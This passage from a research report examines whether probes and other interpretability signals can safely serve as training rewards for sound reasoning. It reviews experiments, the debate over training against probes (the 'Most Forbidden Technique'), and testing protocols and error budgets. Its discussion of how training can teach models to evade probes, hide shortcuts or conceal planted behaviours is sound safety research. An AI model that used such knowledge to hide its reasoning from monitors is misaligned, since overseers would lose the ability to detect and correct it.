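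A frozen copy is also limited because it processes only the text that the trained model wrote, so the same text always gets the same score, whatever process produced it. If the trained model recalls that 16/64 is 1/4 and then writes out a textbook reduction it didn't use, the frozen copy gives this trace the same score as an identical trace from a model that did use those steps. Such a reward could at best favour valid written steps, but it can't directly favour faithful traces or sound computation.

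### Training on a toxicity probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested whether a probe still works after a model has been trained on the probe's scores. They asked Gemma 3 1B, a small model without safety training, to respond to toxic online comments. They labelled the responses with a text classifier and trained linear probes to predict those labels from the model's hidden states at layer 20.

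They used the probes in two ways. One was preference training, in which the original model generated five responses to each of 10,000 comments. The response that the probe scored as least toxic became the preferred one, and the response it scored as most toxic became the rejected one. Training made the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. They also trained a comparison model on pairs selected with the text classifier.

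In supervised training, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, with a penalty for hidden states that the probe considered toxic:

loss = ordinary language-modelling loss + λ · probe's estimate of toxicity.

The probe's own weights stayed fixed, but training could directly adjust the model's weights to lower the probe's estimate. The aim was to learn from toxic text without becoming as toxic. In both experiments, Wehner and Fritz tested the training probes, held-out probes that had played no part in training, and new probes trained on the finished model:

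| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

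The original model gave toxic responses 22 to 23% of the time. Preference training with probes lowered that rate and kept toxicity easy to detect, while training with the text classifier made it harder to detect. Probes had no such advantage in supervised training. The penalty only slightly limited the rise in toxicity, and the probes used in training became slightly less accurate, although new probes worked about as well as before.

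Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages a model to keep the features that separate preferred from rejected responses. A simpler explanation for why the probes still worked after training is that they did all their scoring on the original model before training began, so the model could not earn a better score by changing its hidden states. This doesn't explain why training on the text classifier's choices damaged detection, but each condition had only one training run. The toxicity rates came from 100 test prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four responses. The text classifier also measured the final toxicity, which favours the model trained on its choices.

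A probe can have a high AUROC after training even if its old cut-off no longer works. Wehner and Fritz think that the supervised penalty mainly lowered all the scores while preserving their order. If a toxic response's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and a harmless one's falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the toxic response still scores higher, but a cut-off of 0.5 now misses it. For a soundness probe, the corresponding shift would raise the scores, and the old cut-off would accept unsound attempts.

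Toxicity is an easy test case because it is visible in the text, whereas soundness may not be. No existing classifier can label soundness as easily as toxicity.

### Rewards built on correct answers

An internal training signal can come directly from a model's hidden states, without a probe. In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) encouraged a model's correct attempts at the same problem to have similar hidden states. Their method, Hidden-Align, adds this objective to ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer.

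The model makes ten attempts at each problem. For every attempt with the correct answer, the method takes the last layer's hidden state just before the marker that introduces the answer. It then adds a term to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.001 × (1 − average cosine similarity between correct attempts).

If three correct attempts have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the extra loss is 0.0002. The team chose this position because the hidden states of correct attempts are already fairly similar there, with a similarity of about 0.84, compared with about 0.4 during the reasoning and over 0.9 in the answer.

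Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose at all three model sizes:

| Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With Hidden-Align | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 37.4% | 41.2% | 3.8 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.0% | 58.2% | 6.2 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.3% | 65.7% | 5.4 points |

Wang and colleagues argue that the method helps the model extract what different correct approaches have in common. Their other experiments only partially support this explanation. On four of the benchmarks, Hidden-Align raised the 4B model's accuracy from 41.7% to 49.7%, but pushing apart the hidden states of all attempts, right or wrong, also raised it, to 45.2%. Accuracy also depended on the weight of the extra term, falling to 43.8% when the weight was halved and to 40.4% when it was multiplied by five. The team compared settings on benchmarks that also appear in the main results, which may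 have inflated the 4B gain, so the gains at the other two sizes are more reassuring.

Even if the method reliably improves accuracy, it does not favor sound reasoning over unsound reasoning. If one attempt properly reduces 16/64 to 1/4 and another gets the same answer by striking out the 6s, the extra loss would make their hidden states more similar. It might then be harder to distinguish the valid reduction from the invalid one with a probe at that position.

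A reward for each step could have the same weakness. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict how much each paragraph of a trace changes the chance of a correct final answer. They estimated that chance by sampling continuations from just before and just after the paragraph. If it rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the paragraph scores 0.5. They used the probe to guide a search among possible steps, not to train the model. If the probe's score were used as a reward, it would encourage any step that makes the right answer more likely, including an invalid one.

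### Correcting what preference data rewards

Internal signals can also adjust an existing reward. In preference data, preferred responses may differ from rejected ones in ways nobody meant to reward, such as more bold text. Bhalla and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Features as Rewards*, used sparse autoencoder features to look for such differences in Dolci, an open preference dataset, and then trained Llama 3.1 8B on it. Differences between preferred and rejected responses explained 90% of the variation in how groups of features changed during training. When the team analyzed different kinds of prompt separately, the differences explained 58%.

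One unwanted lesson in the data was to comply with harmful requests. To counter such lessons, the team tested a method called reward shaping, which subtracts an internal score from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ · score for the unwanted concept.

For example, if a response has a reward of 2 and a bold-text score of 1.5, λ = 0.5 gives a new reward of 2 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25. Reversing the sign of λ encourages the concept instead.

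Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the most consistent method for increasing refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It was less precise for formatting. Targeting one feature of style, such as bold text, often made others, such as emoji and tables, less common too. Linear probes seemed to detect a general style, while sparse autoencoder features were more specific but had less effect on the target.

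A soundness probe could have the same problem. If valid solutions in its training data tend to be neatly formatted, a reward based on the probe might produce neater solutions without improving the arguments.

Some behaviours were hard to change. The team tried to reduce four that appeared only with particular kinds of prompt, including flattery in answers about physics and invented web links on sensitive topics. The best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. When the team targeted flattery in general, a stronger adjustment reduced overall accuracy but left flattery at about its level before preference training. The team suggests the data contained too few clear examples. Pairs in which both answers are correct but only one argument is sound may be similarly rare in ordinary data, so developers might have to create them.

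### Whether to train on interpretability

Some researchers think that developers should keep interpretability out of training and use it only to test the finished model. A test is more informative if nobody has trained the model to pass it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, calls training on interpretability "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argues that developers should train on a model's outputs and never on the tools they use to understand how it produced them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, similarly argued in 2022 that penalising the bad thoughts a detector finds also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

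This argument is especially strong for reasoning. Answer keys and step graders can both pass a response whose written reasoning looks correct, even though the model reached the answer by a shortcut. An internal test might be the best remaining way to detect the shortcut, and developers would lose it if training made it unreliable.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for studying the technique before ruling it out. All training uses an imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow measures of behaviour but forbid measures of internals. Some goals, such as having a model act for the right reasons, may also be easier to specify in terms of its internals. He adds that interpretability has not yet been shown to be a reliable test, so developers may be protecting a safeguard that doesn't work well yet.

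Nanda also thinks the outcome depends on which solution is easier to learn. If a model can earn the reward only by defeating the probe, the probe has to be very robust. If the model can also earn it through the desired behaviour, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than that behaviour is to learn. In the hallucination experiment, retracting a doubtful claim was probably quite easy. But finding a sound proof may be much harder than writing something that a probe wrongly classifies as sound.

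Critics reply that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. If a method seems to work, companies may adopt it before anyone shows that it damages their tests, and without an independent detector they might not notice the damage. Nanda expects adding probes to the training of leading models to be hard enough to deter casual use, but other researchers think the engineering would take only days.

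Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky about straightforward uses in language models. His defence applies to a different design, inspired by the brain, in which beliefs and desires are separate, prediction trains the beliefs, and rewards change only the desires. An interpretability tool could then read the beliefs and influence the reward without directly training the beliefs to become unreadable. He compares this with compassion, where believing that a distant friend is suffering can affect a person's motivation.

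In February 2026, Byrnes added the correction that the separation prevents the reward from directly creating a deceptive plan that evades the detector, but not from reinforcing one. Suppose such a system already has two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the detector. If it happens to try the other, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. Byrnes still considers the design worth studying. The design offers little reassurance about present language models, which have no such separation.

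Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) defends using interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. It accepts that naive training against a probe can teach the model to fool the probe, and argues that developers should avoid "fighting backprop", or trying to block something that the rest of training strongly encourages. For instance, if the data requires a concept, removing one internal direction for it will eventually fail because the model will find another way to represent it.

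Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, so that the test stays independent. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Testing happens less often, so it could use slower tools, such as language models trained to answer questions about hidden states. Goodfire describes this solution as hypothetical and acknowledges that many tools share assumptions about how models represent information. If training breaks one of those assumptions, several apparently independent tests could fail together.

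The evidence so far doesn't settle the dispute. Prasad and colleagues and Wehner and Fritz both found that probes still worked after training, but their experiments were short and dealt with properties that a grader could judge from text. Bhalla and colleagues steered a model towards refusals during training and found that the steering direction for refusal became less effective afterwards. Recomputing the direction from the trained model recovered only part of the effect. None of these studies trained a model to reason soundly.

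### Frozen and retrained probes

Much of the practical disagreement concerns which model a probe reads and whether the probe changes during training:

| Arrangement | What can affect the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe on a frozen copy | The trained model's text | It can't see how the trained model produced the text |
| Fixed probe on the model in training | Text and hidden states | The property may move to a direction the probe doesn't read |
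| Probe repeatedly retrained on the model in training | Text and hidden states | Training may favour states in which such probes can't read the property |

A fixed probe on a frozen copy is close to an ordinary reward model, which is usually a language model with a small scoring layer on its last hidden state. The main difference is that developers train the whole reward model, whereas Prasad and colleagues trained only the probes. The reward is based on the frozen copy's hidden states rather than those of the model being trained, so it provides no direct evidence about how that model reasons.

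A fixed probe on a model during training could, in principle, distinguish a remembered answer from one that the written steps produced. But if training moves this information to another direction, the probe will no longer detect it. Researchers may still be able to recover it with a new probe afterwards, as Wehner and Fritz did for toxicity.

Retraining the probe regularly, for example every 100 steps, would keep it up to date and probably make the reward more effective. Nanda worries more about this arrangement because each new probe blocks the previous way of escaping detection. Over time, training may favour representations that no probe of that kind can read. Nobody yet knows how quickly this would happen, or whether more flexible probes would still work.

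Repeated retraining also requires new labels, because the model's attempts change during training. A text classifier can label toxic responses automatically, but labeling computation as sound would require new interventions or tests on related problems at each stage.

Developers can avoid this pressure by training a new probe only after reinforcement learning has ended. The new probe remains an independent check only while they don't optimise for its result. If they train 20 versions of a model and release the one that the probe scores highest, they are again selecting partly for the probe's errors.

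## Tests a signal should pass before it becomes a reward

Developers can test for most of the known failures of probes and circuit analyses before a training run amplifies them, but there seems to be no agreed procedure for doing so. Versions of most of the tests below appear in published work. The order, the numerical pass marks and the requirement to pass every test come from this report's synthesis of that work.

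### Before training

The developer first states whether the signal is supposed to detect valid steps, a trace that matches the process, or a sound computation. The claim also needs to specify a class of problems, a cut-off and a maximum rate of false acceptances. For example, a developer might claim that on fraction problems with numbers below 1,000, a probe with a cut-off of 0.9 accepts at most 1% of traces containing an invalid step, whether or not the answer is correct. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and a claim this specific is at least falsifiable.

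Five tests then follow, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Test | Design | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross answers with validity | Use equal numbers of all four combinations of right or wrong answer and valid or invalid reasoning | The signal reads more than correctness | Flaws missing from the set |
| Beat the baselines | Fit predictors to the text, the difficulty and the model's confidence, and require a preset gain over the best one | The internals add something those predictors miss | A stronger reader of the text might close the gap |
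| Compare within questions | Rank sound and unsound attempts at the same question | Difficulty alone can't explain the score | Length, pace and style |
| Change the domain and the flaw | Leave out one domain or type of flaw in training, test on it, and report each separately | The signal carries over to those cases | Flaws nobody thought to include |
| Intervene | Change the claimed mechanism, and compare with equally large changes elsewhere | The model uses that mechanism on those inputs | Other paths and other inputs |

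Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, ran several of these tests on a probe that predicts unstable confidence, not unsound reasoning. They wrote 155 families of four physics problems that differ only in a detail that can't affect the answer. In one family, the model must find an object's kinetic energy, and the irrelevant detail is the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by almost two thirds as the area rose from 10 to 80 square metres. They classed a family as sensitive if this probability fell by a factor of about 1.65 or more, and set that threshold before training any probe.

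At its best layer, the probe predicted sensitivity in unseen families with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier using the words of the prompt scored 0.651, and one fitted to the model's uncertainty about its next token scored 0.727. The probe beat the better baseline by only 0.033, so a developer who required a gain of 0.05 would have rejected it.

The team also built 15 new families after training. A probe with fixed weights scored 0.820 on all of them together, but only 0.67 to 0.69 within each type of irrelevant detail. Much of the higher score may have come from telling the types apart, which is why the table lists separate results as a requirement.

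A signal that detects one kind of flaw can fail completely on a new kind. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their shortcut detector that tracks the probability of the true answer during the trace. In mathematics, its AUROC was 0.947 when a hidden hint supplied the true answer, but 0.100 when a faulty checker had taught the model to give wrong answers. With the faulty checker, the detector usually ranked shortcuts as less suspicious than honest attempts.

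Barez and colleagues also require that any probe analysis report the trend across layers as well as the best layer, and that it be repeated with different random seeds and data splits. Otherwise, the result may be due to one lucky layer or split.

The intervention test is essential for a claim about the model's procedure, but not for a probe that only has to detect invalid steps. Mishra and colleagues switched off four attention heads for 20 strongly sensitive families. This more than cancelled the average drop in confidence, while random changes of the same size removed about 2% of the drop. All 20 families had the same type of irrelevant detail, so the result may not extend to other types.

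*MechRL* (2026) rewards an agent for finding circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour, and uses three checks to catch circuits that merely exploit the reward. The circuit should contain the parts that human researchers had already identified, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of equal size should do worse. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of this kind. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports such measures separately because they can disagree.

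### Networks with known circuits

All these tests are easier to interpret when researchers know the right answer. They can ensure this by building the mechanism into the network. *Tracr* (2023) compiles a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the circuit in advance. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 such programs with their compiled networks.

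Compiled networks are much simpler than language models, and a method that works on them may fail on weights learned from data. *InterpBench* (2024) narrows this gap with transformers trained to implement the same circuits as compiled ones. It contains 85 such networks and one trained to complete sentences with the right name, as in the GPT-2 experiments on Mary and John.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), measured how well current methods find circuits. The team trained a network with a known circuit for the name task and used each method to rank the connections between the network's parts. The best method, a fast approximation to activation patching, separated connections in the circuit from the rest with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Exact patching of one connection at a time scored only 0.28, possibly because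 the team had to use fewer examples, or because the effect of removing one connection doesn't predict the effect of removing several.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate intermediate values, such as the 1 carried when adding 17 and 25. If a method has located the carry, replacing it with the value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method produced the expected answer in 65% of cases at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but results for Gemma 2 2B were at chance. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw entries of the hidden state. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best result for the carry was still 65% in a later contest on the same benchmark.

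The methods may have scored low because Llama adds without carrying, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, in which case there is no carrying for them to find. We can tell a poor method from a wrong hypothesis only by testing on a network whose mechanism is known.

The standard score for circuits, usually called faithfulness, can also rank the wrong circuit higher. It measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output when researchers replace everything outside the circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had found in language models. In 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher score matched the model's answers less often on new prompts.

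The score depends heavily on the choice of replacement values. On one InterpBench task, the team compared the known circuit with altered versions of it. The worse circuit scored higher in 1% of comparisons when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 72% when they were zeros. If a developer used such a score as a reward, training could favour circuits that are merely robust to the replacements.

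### Models with planted shortcuts

Researchers can also train a model to take a shortcut and then test whether a signal detects it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses training data in which a cue always agrees with the answer, then breaks that link at test time and measures how often the model follows the cue. For example, if the task is simplifying fractions, the training set might contain 16/64, 19/95 and 26/65, where striking out the shared digit gives the right answer, and the test set might contain 12/24, where it doesn't. The correct rule must also be learnable from the training data, or the model could fail the test for a reason other than the shortcut.

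A planted shortcut lets us label a model's general tendency but not each attempt, because a model that usually strikes out digits may sometimes divide properly. Labelling individual attempts requires a further check, such as removing the hint, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Several interpretability tools have done poorly even on simple planted rules. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using one to four of ten listed facts, for example about a car. A language model then saw ten decisions, with or without a tool's output, and predicted new ones. When the models gave no explanation of their decisions, accuracy was 75.0% without a tool, 74.9% with sparse autoencoder features and 73.3% with circuit tracing. The best method, which estimates how strongly each fact affects the output, reached 79.7%. The pattern was similar when the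 models gave false explanations.

*Pando* and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) both measure what a tool adds to a predictor that already has the same examples. The latter notes that gains on planted behaviour may not transfer to behaviour that arises naturally.

How researchers train a behaviour into a model affects how easy it is to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Detection success still varied widely, and was often lower when the team mixed the quirk into a normal stage of training, which is more realistic than adding it at the end.

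A soundness signal should be tested on models with shortcuts planted in several ways, including during ordinary training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that such models should show the planted behaviour reliably and keep their general abilities. *AuditBench* (2026) found that models with hidden behaviours often admitted to them when asked, and trained the models not to. Without that training, simply asking the model might be enough to pass a test meant for internal signals.

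### Proofs about models and proofs by models

A compact proof uses an account of a network's mechanism to guarantee a minimum accuracy over a whole class of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whatever receives the most attention. The team compared proofs that use this account to different degrees:

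| Proof | What it relies on | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Running all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | about 2^47 |
| Cubic | Separating the paths through the network | 95.3% | about 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | More of the mechanism within each path | 70.2% | about 2^21 |

The true accuracy is 99.9%. The shorter proofs guarantee less because the account leaves small parts of the network unexplained, and a proof must allow for the worst way these could combine. In larger networks, the resulting errors can compound until the guarantee is useless.

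The quality of the guarantee also measures the quality of the explanation, since a better explanation gives a higher bound or a shorter proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used this measure to argue that earlier explanations of networks that combine permutations were incomplete. However, a high bound doesn't require any explanation, since checking every input by brute force gives the highest bound without using the mechanism.

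Newer work aims for guarantees about parts of the analysis. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a region of similar inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied sparse substitutes for the layers of models from five language model families. Small changes to the input that barely affected its meaning changed which features were dominant. They then computed guaranteed limits on how far a substitute can depart from the original. Both kinds of guarantee concern how well an explanation matches a model, so an explanation can meet them even when the model reasons unsoundly.

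Models can also write proofs for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. An accepted proof is valid, provided that the formal statement matches the meaning of the original question. The program checks only the finished text, so it can't show whether the model worked the proof out, remembered it from training data or tried thousands of guesses until one passed.

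Proofs checked by a program are a good source of labels for valid steps, but not for faithful traces or sound computation. They could also supply invalid arguments for true conclusions, which are rare, if a researcher replaced one inference in an accepted proof with an invalid one. Collecting rejected proofs would be less useful, because the program also rejects typing errors and valid steps that lack detail.

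Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, tested whether a model's behaviour matches its trace by treating the trace as a program. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs, and their owner uses 3, then 4, and sells the rest at $2 each. Llama 2 7B wrongly multiplied 16 by 3 at the start and ended with $82. With a price of $5, the same steps would give $205, but the model answered $450, so it wasn't consistently following the procedure it had written.

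The first answer was correct on 31.6% of the 847 questions, and on 60.6% of those where the trace passed this test. The test rejected 45.5% of the correct traces. It is a weak test of faithfulness, since a model can behave as its trace predicts while computing the answer in another way.

### The error budget

Suppose a signal accepts none of 300 independent unsound cases. If its true false-acceptance rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^300. This equals 5% when p is 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on this rate is about 1%. A single false acceptance would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

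The cases must be independent. Rewording each of 30 flawed arguments ten times may provide little more evidence than the original 30, which would give a bound of about 10%.

A rate of 1% is high for training. In a batch with 64 unsound attempts, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

1 − 0.99^64 = 0.47.

Over 1,000 such batches, the signal would reward about 640 unsound attempts. Keeping the chance of any false acceptance to 5% per batch would require a false-acceptance rate of about 0.08%. Demonstrating that rate would take about 3,700 independent cases without a false acceptance.

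The harm also depends on how many attempts are sound. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for checkers of final answers that applies equally to soundness. If a share α of attempts is sound, and the signal accepts all of those and a share ε of the others, then the unsound share of accepted attempts is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

With ε = 1%, this gives:

| Sound attempts | Unsound share of accepted attempts |
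|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% |

The signal is least trustworthy on the hardest problems, where a developer would most want it. Sampling more attempts doesn't solve this. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that when a model retries coding problems until an imperfect test accepts a solution, the rate of false positives rises with the number of attempts. The problems that need many attempts tend to be those the model rarely solves correctly.

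Checking the same attempt repeatedly helps only if the checker's mistakes are random. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 40% of attempts are correct, and the checker always accepts 90% of the correct ones and always rejects the other 10%. It also accepts wrong attempts about 47% of the time on average, and some of them more than half the time. With a single check, 56% of accepted attempts are correct. Taking a majority vote over many checks lowers that share to 50%, because the vote accepts every wrong attempt that the checker accepts more than half the time. A fixed probe always gives the same hidden states the same score, so repeating it doesn't help.

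### During and after training

The 1% bound applies only to attempts like those in the test, and training changes the attempts. Before training, a developer can simulate part of this change by selecting the highest-scoring attempt from increasingly large samples, up to several thousand per question, and having an independent evaluator judge whether each selected attempt is sound. The high-scoring trick that appears in one attempt in 10,000 would rarely be selected from eight attempts, but it would be selected 2.5% of the time from 256 and 63% of the time from 10,000.

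If soundness holds steady or improves as the score rises, the signal can withstand that much selection among the original model's attempts. This test can't detect tricks that the model would learn only during training, so the developer needs to repeat it on saved copies of the model as training proceeds.

The evaluator must not be used in the reward or in deciding which copy of the model to release. Its labels should come from a different source than the probe's, so that they don't both miss the same flawed arguments. Human experts, proof assistants and tests on altered questions can provide these labels. They are slower, but they need to cover only a sample.

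After training, the developer fits a fresh probe to new labelled attempts from the trained model and compares it with the old one:

| Old probe | Fresh probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The property is still readable in much the same way |
| Fails | Works | The information has moved, or the old cut-off no longer fits |
| Fails | Fails | This kind of probe can no longer read the property, or the new data are too few or too poorly labelled |

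Even the first outcome shows only that the probes can still distinguish sound attempts from unsound ones, not that reasoning has improved. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training against probes that the team kept refitting made a model more honest on a standard test without making it less useful, and that the team could still monitor it. Whether this would hold for soundness is unknown.

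The most direct behavioural test for a shortcut is to compare the model's accuracy when the cue it may be using is correct, missing and misleading, both before and after training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models that learned to use hidden hints earned more reward than models trained without them, but failed when the hints were missing or wrong. A model that is equally accurate in all three conditions isn't relying on that cue, but it may be relying on another.

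Finally, the developer needs to write a stopping rule before training starts. Xun's study of steering is a useful example because it set out in advance what each possible failure would mean. *EvalStop* (2026) stops training when results on separate evaluations get worse. In its tests, evaluating after every 5% of planned training saved 24% of the computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. When a rule based only on the training loss stopped a run, it was right about half the time, because the loss levelled off in both healthy and faulty runs.

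One possible rule for a soundness reward, again a synthesis, is to stop training if the independent evaluator finds significantly fewer sound attempts than at the start, if false acceptances on new unsound attempts exceed their limit, or if accuracy without the cue falls by more than a preset amount. The thresholds have to allow for repeated checks. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy run would have a 64% chance of being stopped. Lowering the false-alarm chance to 0.25% per check keeps the overall chance below 5%, but makes real declines harder to detect unless each check uses more cases.

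When a trigger fires, the developer returns to the last copy that passed every check. A revised signal then needs new test cases, because adjusting it until it passes the old ones would turn them into training data.
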